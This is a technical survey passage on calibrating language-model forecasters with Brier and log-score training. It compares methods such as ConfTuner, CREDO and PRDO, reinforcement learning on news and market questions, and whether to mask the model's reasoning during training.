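A model that forecasts without reasoning can still use a poll quoted in an article, but it cannot write out intermediate steps, such as adding up the seats a coalition would win in each region. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of omitting reasoning on multiple-choice questions with four small models. Models trained on the log score to answer without reasoning had better Brier scores than models that reasoned and were rewarded for correctness, but worse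 ones than models that reasoned and were scored on their answer probabilities. For event forecasts, omitting reasoning may do little harm if the prompt already contains the evidence. In the test by Sarfati and colleagues, reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy.

The user also loses a readable argument for the forecast. The model could write one afterward, but that text would not have influenced the forecast, so it would be a poor guide to how the model produced the number.

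### The score of a sampled number and the score of the mean

Fix the question and any reasoning, and let πᵢ be the probability that the model writes the number vᵢ. The first possible objective is the expected score of a sampled number:

sampled-number loss = Σ πᵢ(vᵢ − y)²

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a Brier reward, which optimizes the expected Brier score of the model's forecasts. Adding up the losses of all the numbers the model could output, each weighted by its probability, gives the same objective without the noise from sampling one.

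The second objective scores the mean forecast, m = Σ πᵢvᵢ:

mean-forecast loss = (m − y)²

Writing vᵢ − y as (vᵢ − m) + (m − y) and expanding the square connects the two. The cross term averages to zero because m is the mean, which leaves

Σ πᵢ(vᵢ − y)² = (m − y)² + Σ πᵢ(vᵢ − m)²

The last term is the variance of the stated number, so sampling the number instead of stating its mean adds exactly that variance to the expected loss, whatever the outcome. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* and show that sampling also increases the expected loss under any strictly convex loss. In the running example, the stated number is 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half, so its mean is 0.8. The expected loss is 0.23 with the sampled number and 0.22 with the mean, and the difference of 0.01 is the variance.

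The table gives the expected losses for an event with a true probability of 0.7:

| Numbers the model writes | Mean forecast | Sampled-number loss | Mean-forecast loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or 0.9, half each | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Always 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 or 0.9, half each | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 1 with probability 0.7, otherwise 0 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

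The sampled-number loss is a weighted average of the losses of the individual numbers, so it is lowest when all the probability is on the best one. The mean-forecast loss depends only on the mean, so every distribution with a mean of 0.7 has the same loss. A developer who trains on the mean must also use the mean as the forecast, because any single number the third model writes will be 0.5 or 0.9.

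The last two rows cover a model that can answer only "yes" (1) or "no" (0). The sampled-number loss trains this model toward certainty, as a correctness reward does, while the mean-forecast loss trains it toward a 70% probability of "yes". The sampled-number loss therefore suits forecasts written as numbers but not yes-or-no tokens.

Both objectives include every number in every update, even numbers the model would rarely sample, but the training signal for those is still weak.

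The gap between the objectives also depends on how much the forecast varies after the same passage of reasoning. If one passage always leads to 0.7 and another always leads to 0.9, there is no such variation, and the two losses are identical.

### ConfTuner

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train a model's stated confidence on the sampled-number objective, which they call the tokenized Brier score. One step works like this:

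1. The model answers a question in a sentence or two and begins to state its confidence.
2. The program reads the model's internal scores for the number tokens, either 0 to 100 or 0 to 9, and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. It checks whether the answer is right, which sets y to 1 or 0, and computes the loss over all the numbers.
4. It differentiates this loss and updates a small adapter.

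Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the true chance of being right. If that chance is 66.7%, the loss is lowest when the model outputs 67% every time.

They trained three models on HotpotQA with 2,000 questions and one response to each, which took about four minutes on four graphics processors. The averages below cover HotpotQA and four datasets not used in this training. "Ranking" is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

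| Model | HotpotQA ECE: before, after | Average ECE: before, after | Average ranking: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480, 0.041 | 0.277, 0.108 | 0.59, 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631, 0.421 | 0.378, 0.287 | 0.62, 0.69 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677, 0.103 | 0.439, 0.188 | 0.52, 0.68 |

Qwen's ECE was still 0.42 on the kind of question it was trained on. The proof describes the optimum, but training may not reach it. One possible cause is that training only weakly reinforces the lower numbers when the model starts with nearly all its probability on the highest ones.

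No gradient rewards the answer text, and these short responses contain little reasoning. But the adapter changes the model that writes the text, so it can still affect the responses. Llama sometimes omitted its confidence or repeated itself until Li and colleagues added a second loss that trained it to reproduce ordinary responses. Ministral's accuracy fell by almost six percentage points on one dataset and rose by about as much on another.

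A developer who wants to rule out such effects can leave the model's weights unchanged. When Li and colleagues froze Llama and trained only a final linear layer to produce the confidence, the average ECE was 0.131, which achieved most of the improvement from 0.277 to 0.108. They also trained Llama to state a confidence in GPT-4o's answers. The average ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Similarly, one model could write the reasoning and a second could learn to turn it into a forecast.

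### A two-token readout for models that reason

The method of Fan and colleagues, called CREDO, has the model write its reasoning and answer, followed by an analysis of what might be wrong. The program then compares the probabilities of two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low:

c = π(high) / (π(high) + π(low))

The forecast c is the predicted mean of an outcome that is 1 if the rollout is correct and 0 if it is not. CREDO trains c by differentiating the squared error (c − t)², where the target t is the average of the rollout's own correctness and its group's accuracy. Ma and colleagues' DCPO uses the same target, but its absolute error biases forecasts towards overconfidence, which the squared error avoids.

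CREDO uses one policy gradient to train the reasoning and answer for correctness, with more weight on rollouts whose confidence was far from the result. A second policy gradient rewards the analysis when c is close to t. The calibration reward therefore never directly reinforces the reasoning that led to the answer, but the regression loss can still change that reasoning through the shared weights.

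Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and on programming. The table gives one run of each method in mathematics, averaged over seven test sets:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a correctness reward | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.179 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.181 |
| DCPO | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.195 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.088 |
| CREDO, with the readout trained only by a reward | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.252 |
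| CREDO, with the mean of the digit tokens as the readout | 67.6% | 0.251 | 0.218 |
| GRPO with a separate confidence layer | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.111 |

Sampling noise explains little of CREDO's lead. Fan and colleagues also scored the finished GRPO, RLCR and DCPO models using the mean over their digit tokens instead of the numbers they wrote. This improved the ranking of right and wrong answers each time, but over three runs in mathematics, the Brier scores fell by at most 0.007. The variance of the written number had therefore added very little to these models' Brier scores.

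The differentiable loss matters more. Training the same two tokens with only a reward gave an ECE of 0.262. Training on the differentiable mean of the digit tokens gave an ECE of 0.251, so a differentiable mean is not enough either. Fan and colleagues think the digits provide a weaker training signal. One possible reason is that the gradient of the mean with respect to a number's internal score is the number's probability times its difference from the mean, πᵢ(vᵢ − m), which is close to zero for every number once a single number has nearly all the probability.

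The last row matters most to readers worried about how training affects the reasoning. A separate layer, trained to predict correctness but not used in training the text, came within about 0.01 of CREDO's ECE. It did worse in programming, where its ECE was 0.125 and CREDO's was 0.052.

When Gao and colleagues reproduced CREDO on smaller Qwen3 models, the models often became overconfident. The models judged whether a proposed answer to a school mathematics problem was right. In one run, average confidence rose from 0.61 to 1.00 between steps 20 and 40, when the model was right about 78% of the time. In four of six runs, every test confidence ended above 0.99995. Gao and colleagues had not tuned the method and used groups of four rollouts instead of eight, so this does not refute the original result. They suspect that the base model's readout was already close to 0 or 1, and that dividing the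 confidence reward by its standard deviation then favoured the majority result in each group.

### Scoring the answer after each passage of reasoning

Gao and colleagues' own method, Post-Rationale Distribution Optimization (PRDO), needs no separate statement of confidence. It reads the probabilities of the answer options themselves. For each question, the model writes four passages of reasoning, usually of at most 256 tokens. After each one, the program adds an answer marker if the model has not written it, and reads the probability of every option. The Brier reward is

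1 − Σ (uₖ − yₖ)²

where uₖ is the probability of option k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The program differentiates this reward through the probabilities.

The reasoning gets no reward. The only loss on its tokens is what Gao and colleagues call an anchor, a small KL penalty for departing from the original model. But all the weights are trainable, so the loss on the answer can still change the reasoning indirectly.

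The comparison of PRDO with GRPO under a correctness reward used four models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. Both methods used the same questions and number of updates, with four passages per question. Before any correction, the models trained with GRPO gave at least 0.99 confidence to 60.6% to 68.5% of their wrong answers on these questions. With the Brier reward, the share was 0.3% to 1.2%.

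Gao and colleagues then applied temperature scaling to every model, but this simple correction did not remove PRDO's advantage. PRDO's Brier score was still 0.068 to 0.080 lower on a scale from 0 to 2, and its accuracy was 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points higher. Scaling made GRPO's confidence less extreme but barely changed how its answers ranked by confidence, and many of its mistakes were still among its most confident answers.

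This difference affects whether a system can keep its error rate below 20% by answering only when its confidence exceeds some threshold. Using separate calibration questions and a statistical guarantee, Gao and colleagues found such a threshold in 10 of 12 PRDO runs and in none of 12 GRPO runs.

Unlike GRPO, PRDO has an exact gradient and uses a proper score. To find out which matters, Gao and colleagues replaced the Brier reward with the linear score 2u − 1, where u is the probability of the correct option. This score equals the expected reward when a sampled answer earns +1 if right and −1 if wrong, so the linear version applies the sampled-number objective to answer tokens, but with an exact gradient. The Brier version's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones in three of four combinations of model and task, with no difference in accuracy. The linear version was more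 overconfident in all four, as measured by the temperature needed to correct it, so an exact gradient alone does not prevent overconfidence.

On questions with one correct answer, the linear score and the Brier score are both best when the model is certain of that answer. They affect training differently because a model with limited capacity and training cannot tell all its questions apart. If it gets 70% of a group of similar-looking questions right, the linear score pushes its confidence on them towards 100%, while the Brier score pushes it towards 70%.

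The program could also average the four readouts for a question and score the average. By the same algebra as before, this lowers the Brier loss by the variance between the passages, so it rewards differences between their readouts. For an event with a probability of 0.7, readouts of 0.5 and 0.9 would score the same as two readouts of 0.7, but a user who gets one passage would see only 0.5 or 0.9. Scoring each readout separately gave better single forecasts in three of four combinations and, more surprisingly, better averaged forecasts in all four.

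### When the Brier readout saturates

PRDO was less successful at checking proposed answers to mathematics problems. Over five runs, the smallest model was 2.0 percentage points less accurate with PRDO than with GRPO, though it ranked its errors better. With Qwen3-1.7B, the Brier readout saturated, with 92.3% of wrong answers having a confidence of at least 0.99. The log score saturated less and did better there.

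The gradients suggest why. For a yes-or-no readout q, the derivative of each loss with respect to the log-odds is

Brier: 2(q − y)q(1 − q)

log: q − y

Suppose q is 0.99 and the event does not happen. The Brier derivative is about 0.02 and the log derivative is 0.99, so the log score corrects the mistake 50 times as strongly. At 0.999 the ratio is about 500. A readout that has become nearly certain can hardly recover under the Brier score, even though the score has the right optimum. The log score is probably the better choice for a forecaster that is nearly certain before training, like the Qwen3 models that Yaldiz and colleagues tested. Alternatively, the developer can divide the log-odds by a fixed temperature before training begins.

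Removing the anchor also helped, but the reasoning changed. The share of wrong answers that received at least 0.99 confidence fell from 92.3% to 30.9%, averaged over three runs, one of which stayed largely saturated. But the share of responses without the answer marker rose from 8.8% to 44.6%. In one run with the smallest model on multiple-choice questions, the reasoning shrank to an average of 13 tokens. Keeping the reward off the reasoning is therefore not enough to preserve it when the same weights produce both the reasoning and the forecast.

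### From correct answers to chance events

The main experiments with ConfTuner, CREDO and PRDO all use questions with correct answers, and none tests forecasts of future events. The closest is a small experiment by Gao and colleagues with ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People often disagree, so the right output is a spread of probabilities. Each time a pair came up in training, the program drew one person's judgement as the label. When PRDO scored each readout separately, the readouts after different passages were nearly identical. They were also closer to the spread of human judgements than when PRDO scored their average.

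That is encouraging because a single random label is much like a single outcome. But a pair gets a new random label each time it appears, while an event keeps the same outcome. The experiment also did not compare PRDO with GRPO.

In theory, a proper score also works for chance events. *AlphaBet* proves that a single outcome can properly train a forecast, provided nothing reveals more about the outcome than the information available on the forecast date. If the training articles contain later information, the readout will learn to be more certain than is justified in real use.

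A differentiable readout removes the noise from sampling a number, but not the noise in the outcome. The developer therefore needs as many independent events as before, and training repeatedly on the same events can still teach the model their outcomes.

CREDO would also need changes, because its target includes the group's accuracy and it divides its rewards by their standard deviation. Neither is suitable when all the rollouts share one outcome. PRDO has neither problem, but it needs an answer token for every possible outcome, so it suits yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions better than open-ended ones.

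Even a perfectly trained readout cannot supply evidence that the model never found. *AlphaBet* divides a forecaster's avoidable loss into an information gap, due to evidence it did not retrieve, and a reporting gap, due to stating the wrong probability for the evidence it has. Suppose the articles a model has retrieved support a forecast of 0.7, but a fuller search would show that half of such events have a probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.8. If the model forecasts 0.9, its reporting gap is 0.04 and its information gap is 0.01. Training the readout can remove the reporting gap, but removing the information gap requires a better search.

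## Training the reasoning as well on real-world events

Masking the reasoning keeps the reward from directly damaging it, but also from directly improving it. Several groups have applied the reward to everything the model writes, including its reasoning and searches. Most report better calibration afterwards, which is the main evidence against masking the reasoning. These results also seem to contradict the football study, in which Singh and colleagues found that such training corrupted the reasoning.

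### Models that read supplied news

In their 2025 experiments on Polymarket questions, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Each prompt contained a yes-or-no question and news headlines from before a randomly chosen forecast date. They trained it on 10,000 of these questions, once each, in chronological order. A second set of runs added 100,000 questions that a program had written and answered. The reward was the negative Brier score. Their two main methods were a modified GRPO and ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline from each reward. Neither divides by the standard deviation, and both apply the gradient to every token.

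*Future-as-Label* describes a larger model, Qwen3-32B, trained on far fewer questions. A program wrote 5,120 questions from news articles, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash looked up the outcomes. Training again used GRPO without division, with groups of four and the log score as the reward. It took 160 updates of 32 questions each, a single pass through the questions.

The *Forecasting with RL* recipe from Thinking Machines, which sells the model-training service Tinker, is smaller still. It uses 1,024 prediction-market questions, goes through them twice, and samples 32 forecasts per question. The reward is 1 minus the Brier loss. The recipe does not mention the standard deviation.

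| Model and method | Test questions | Brier score: before, after | ECE: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215, 0.190 | 0.089, 0.062 |
| 14B model, GRPO without division | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215, 0.192 | 0.089, 0.054 |
| Qwen3-32B, GRPO without division | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247, 0.179 | 0.218, 0.104 |
| Qwen3-32B, GRPO without division | 500 written from news | 0.243, 0.198 | 0.173, 0.060 |
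| Qwen3.8-27B, Thinking Machines recipe | 256 from prediction markets | 0.200, 0.171 | not given |
| GLM-5.3, Thinking Machines recipe | 256 from prediction markets | 0.205, 0.153 | not given |

The evidence for better calibration is strongest for Qwen3-32B. Its ECE fell by more than 0.11 on both test sets, which is more than the ECE of about 0.05 that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have by chance on 500 questions. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the drop of about 0.03 is only suggestive because the intervals extend about 0.02 on either side of each trained model's ECE. About 0.01 of GLM-5.3's improvement in Brier score comes from the model no longer giving malformed answers.

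Recalibrating the original models might have achieved much of this improvement without reinforcement learning. The miscalibration term of the Brier score is at least the square of the ECE, because an average of squared gaps is never smaller than the square of the average gap. On the Metaculus questions, miscalibration therefore accounted for at least 0.047 of the original Qwen3-32B's Brier score, or slightly less after allowing for chance. Training improved that score by 0.068, so perfect recalibration could have supplied about two thirds of the improvement. The share is also about two thirds on the other test set, and at least a third for the 14-billion-parameter model. Neither paper compares the trained model with a recalibrated version of the original.

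Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions asking whether an event would happen by a given date. Mantic used the Brier score as the reward and did not divide by the standard deviation. On questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on a rescaled log score, where a 50% forecast gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. This corresponds to a rise in the average log score from −0.43 to −0.38. Mantic reports neither the Brier score nor the ECE, so the result shows that the forecasts improved but not whether their calibration did.

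That gain of seven points came when research agents had already collected and summarized the evidence for each question. The model also had a tool for describing when the event might happen as a weighted mixture of scenarios. Without the research and the tool, training added only three points. This is consistent with the model learning to weigh evidence during training, although the tool may account for some of the difference.

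Both Qwen3-32B and Mantic's model may have learned facts about the test period from their training outcomes. Qwen3-32B's training forecasts ran until 30 January 2025 and its test forecasts began on 1 February, but some questions took weeks to resolve. Mantic's overlap is much larger because its training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, which covers the whole test period. This overlap could make the trained model look better than it should against frontier models whose knowledge ended before the tournament. It does not easily explain why the gain was larger with research, since both versions presumably trained on the same outcomes.

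### Safeguards and the failures they address

Turtel and colleagues also report what went wrong without safeguards. After training with standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Asked whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model reasoned that the chance was "extremely low, almost zero" and then wrote 0.000. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduced the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but some responses began switching between Chinese and English mid-sentence, and others contained fragments and gibberish.

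The division therefore explains the extreme forecasts but not the damaged text. To protect the text, Turtel and colleagues used a separate program to check each response and apply the penalties for gibberish, non-English text and missing explanations. The program can also add a bonus for a good explanation. With all the safeguards and the larger training set, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme and the responses contained less gibberish, though some ungrammatical phrases remained.

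Length limits keep a response from running on without reaching a forecast. The program that checks the text also cuts off anything beyond 16,000 characters to keep its judgements stable. *Future-as-Label* limits forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, which prevents a single forecast of 0 from getting an infinitely bad log score. Mantic found the Brier score more stable than the log score, perhaps because the Brier score is bounded.

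Mantic also had to correct a bias in the gradient that is unrelated to forecasting. It arises when the software that samples responses and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Weighting each advantage by the ratio of the two probabilities reduces the bias.

Early stopping is meant to end training before forecasts drift to 0% and 100%. Turtel and colleagues list it among their safeguards but don't give the rule they used. A developer could stop when the share of extreme forecasts keeps rising but the validation Brier score no longer improves. The rule needs to allow for temporary setbacks. In the Thinking Machines recipe, GLM-5.3's Brier loss was 0.175 at step 16, rose to 0.194 by step 48 and ended at 0.153, so stopping at the first setback would have missed most of the later improvement.

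Turtel and colleagues used each question only once because repeated passes led to severe overfitting, in which the model learned the outcomes. In the Thinking Machines recipe, a second pass did no lasting harm. Qwen3.8-27B's loss was 0.174 after the first pass, rose to 0.193 partway through the second, and then fell to 0.171. Most of the improvement came in the first pass, so the second was hardly worth running.

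Synthetic questions address the shortage of independent outcomes. It is hard to tell how much they helped Turtel and colleagues. With ReMax, the Brier score was 0.199 after training on 10,000 questions and 0.190 after adding 100,000 synthetic ones, but the second score also came from combining seven forecasts per question.

The usual way to combine several forecasts is to take their median, which reduces the effect of one bad sample but does not correct an error that most samples share. When *Future-as-Label* applied a median of seven samples to the untrained Qwen3-32B, the ECE rose slightly on both test sets. In the running example, the median of seven samples is 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half, so the expected Brier loss stays at 0.23. The mean of the seven has a lower expected loss, about 0.221, but it is still biased towards 0.8.

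### Agents that search for their own evidence

A model that is given the news during training can learn to use the evidence but not to find it. In the next group of systems, the model chooses its own searches, and the reward applies to those choices too.

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small agents, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on events that had not yet happened. Each evening, the system issued 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall in a particular range. The agents searched the web and made forecasts. A day later, the system looked up the outcomes, calculated the Brier rewards and updated the models with GRPO. It excluded the text of the search results from the loss, because the agents had not written it, but included their queries and reasoning. On average, the system could not find an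 outcome in time for about 36% of the questions. At that rate, eight days of training would have used about 2,600 outcomes.

Nobody knew the answers when the agents made these forecasts, so this study is the best protected against leaks of any here. Han and colleagues then tested the starting models and all eight daily checkpoints on the same 500 new questions. Brier scores and ECE generally improved from day to day, but the paper shows these results only in graphs. Han and colleagues cite standard GRPO and mention no change to it, so they may have divided by the standard deviation. If so, eight days may have been too short for the resulting bias to outweigh other improvements. The agents could also visit prediction markets, so some of the gain may come from learning to find and copy a price.

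In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) hid market prices for this reason. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 past Polymarket questions and filtered out search results from after the forecast date. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per question, but do not say how they treated the standard deviation. The reward was 1 − (q − y)² for submitting a forecast and 0.55 for submitting nothing. On 265 later questions, the ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the agent made about 40% fewer searches.

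These forecasts were still poor. The trained agent's Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and the crowd scored 0.189. The two ECE figures cover different sets of questions, because the untrained agent submitted forecasts for only 79% of the questions. Learning to search probably wasn't the main cause of the improvement in calibration, since the ECE also fell, from 0.170 to 0.103, in a run with search switched off.

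*AlphaBet* trained an agent, built on GLM-4.5-Air, that searched a dated news archive, read articles, ran calculations and then forecast. During training, the agent forecast each of 1,028 events at about four dates, with a separate Brier reward each time and no division by the standard deviation. On 230 later events, the Brier score summed over answers fell from 0.731 to 0.626. With only one date per event, it fell to 0.668, so reusing an outcome at several dates helped. The advantage was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome.

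To separate searching from forecasting, *AlphaBet* then froze the articles that the original and trained agents had found and had each model forecast from both sets without tools:

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found by the original agent | Articles found by the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, original | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

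Better articles improved the score by about 0.015, and better use of the same articles improved it by about 0.06. More than half of that 0.06 gain appeared even without articles. Without them, the original model did worse than giving every answer the same probability, which scores 0.771. The trained model roughly matched that baseline. Much of the benefit may therefore come from general caution, which masked training could also teach. The remaining 0.025 or so is better evidence for training the reasoning, because it appeared only when the model had articles to interpret.

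### Rewarding justified changes of probability

Scoring forecasts by outcome rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound argument. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 forecasts by leading agents on 30 live questions for faults such as overstated evidence or unsupported changes in probability. The agents picked the right outcome about as often in forecasts with a detected fault as in those without one.

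Their agent, based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, therefore gets its reward from another model, GLM-5.2, which is not given the outcome. The agent works in segments. At the end of each one, it writes down its current probabilities, its evidence and what it still needs to find out, and the system clears everything else from its context. GLM-5.2 then scores the agent's searches, treatment of evidence, inferences and probabilities, and the accuracy of its notes. It gives good scores for changing a probability when new evidence supports the change, and for leaving it alone when nothing relevant has turned up. The total is between 0 and 1, except that fabricated facts and other serious faults give −1.

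On 126 Polymarket questions, most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. The original agent had a Brier score of 0.221. Dividing its work into segments lowered this to 0.193, and supervised training on examples lowered it to 0.162. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.147 with PPO or 0.160 with GRPO. On 229 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark, most of the improvement came from PPO. Supervised training lowered the score only from 0.198 to 0.192, and PPO then lowered it to 0.151.

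Calibration seems to have improved for high-confidence answers. The original model was right 77% of the time when its confidence was above 80%. The PPO model was more than 90% confident in 26 answers, all of which were correct. This is a small sample, and a calibrated forecaster with an average confidence of 95% would get all 26 right about a quarter of the time.

Because this reward does not depend on outcomes, it avoids their noise, the wait for them, and the distortion that GRPO's division causes in outcome scores. But it cannot correct a mistake that the judge shares with the model. If GLM-5.2 rates 0.9 as justified by the evidence in the running example, the reward will train the model to forecast 0.9, no matter how many of these events fail to happen. A developer could reward the reasoning tokens with the rubric and the forecast with a proper score, using a mask to keep the two rewards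 apart, but Chai and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Why football came out differently

The main comparisons in these studies do not include a run with the reasoning masked or a run that forecasts without reasoning. The studies show that training the reasoning as well as the answer can improve a forecaster, but not that it works better than training only the answer. They can therefore be compared with the football study only indirectly, and the studies differ in several other ways.

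Biased advantages could explain the bad football forecasts. If Singh and colleagues divided by the standard deviation when they trained on game results, this would have pushed forecasts towards 0 and 1, as it did for the 14-billion-parameter model. The division would not explain the incoherent reasoning, because Turtel and colleagues saw text break down without it.

Another plausible cause is the small number of independent outcomes. At about 175 forecasts per game, 10,000 forecasts could come from fewer than 60 football games. Levy likewise blamed noise in the outcomes for the weaker results of other attempts to train small models at about the same time as his. Those models had not beaten larger untrained ones. But training can succeed despite this noise. The trained 14-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1 by 0.011 on the Brier score, and the trained Qwen3-32B beat Qwen3-235B on both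 test sets. The Thinking Machines recipe improved two models with questions from at most 613 events. This is plausible if the training mainly corrected a broad habit such as overconfidence, because that takes relatively few outcomes.

The tasks also differ in how much there is to reason about. In football, a table of past results had the same Brier score as the trained model. The gains from Mantic's research and from *AlphaBet*'s articles suggest that news questions leave more room for interpretation. In a simulated market, both of the models that Turtel and colleagues trained earned about 12 cents per dollar staked. Almost all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions that traders had priced between 40 and 60 cents. The models must have extracted some information from the headlines that the price did not reflect. Yet long reasoning may not be necessary even for news. GLM-5.3, which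 improved the most with the Thinking Machines recipe, wrote only about 100 tokens per forecast, compared with about 600 for Qwen3.8-27B.

The simplest explanation for the conflicting results is that most of these studies measured the forecasts and never checked whether the reasoning stayed sound. A forecast can score well despite very poor reasoning. Afifi and colleagues show how the trained agent forecast whether Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The agent searched for his positions in the 2024 campaign and listed what he might do if elected in 2024 as an uncertainty. It forecast 20%, the meeting did not happen, and the forecast scored 0.96 out of 1.

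The football study's warning about the reasoning is therefore consistent with the better forecasts elsewhere. It remains unclear whether masked training would have produced equally good forecasts on news questions.

### Deciding what to train

Until someone runs that comparison, a developer can choose with a few tests on validation questions:

1. Recalibrate the untrained model and measure its Brier score with and without reasoning. If reasoning does not improve the score, train the model to predict directly. This is the likeliest result when a few facts contain most of the information, as in football. If there are also many comparable past events, use their empirical rate as the target.
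2. If reasoning helps, find out where the error enters by swapping balanced and one-sided arguments about the same event, as in the test for copying. A model that writes 0.9 even after a balanced argument needs to change how it turns reasoning into a number, so mask the reasoning.
3. If the model writes 0.9 only after arguments that leave out the opponents' strengths, or if it fails to search for evidence that exists, masked training cannot fix the cause directly. Train everything, provided there are at least several hundred independent outcomes. Use a proper score, advantages without division by the group's standard deviation, and checks on the text.

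How people will use the output can override these tests. If they will rely on the written argument, masking is safer even when the third test favours training everything. Some damage to the text may be acceptable if they need only the forecast.

Anyone who trains the reasoning as well should also train a masked model on the same questions with the same computing budget, and should keep the fully trained model only if its Brier score on later events is clearly better. Detecting a small improvement takes a large test set. On the 1,265 Polymarket questions, the difference of 0.011 between the ReMax model and o1 was only just statistically significant, and a difference of 0.010 was not.

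The developer needs to evaluate the reasoning separately at each checkpoint, because the Brier score measures only the forecast. The developer can delete the forecast from a few hundred responses and ask people, or a model that took no part in training, what probability each argument supports. This would catch a model that gives a correct forecast of 0.7 after arguments that readers take to support 0.9.
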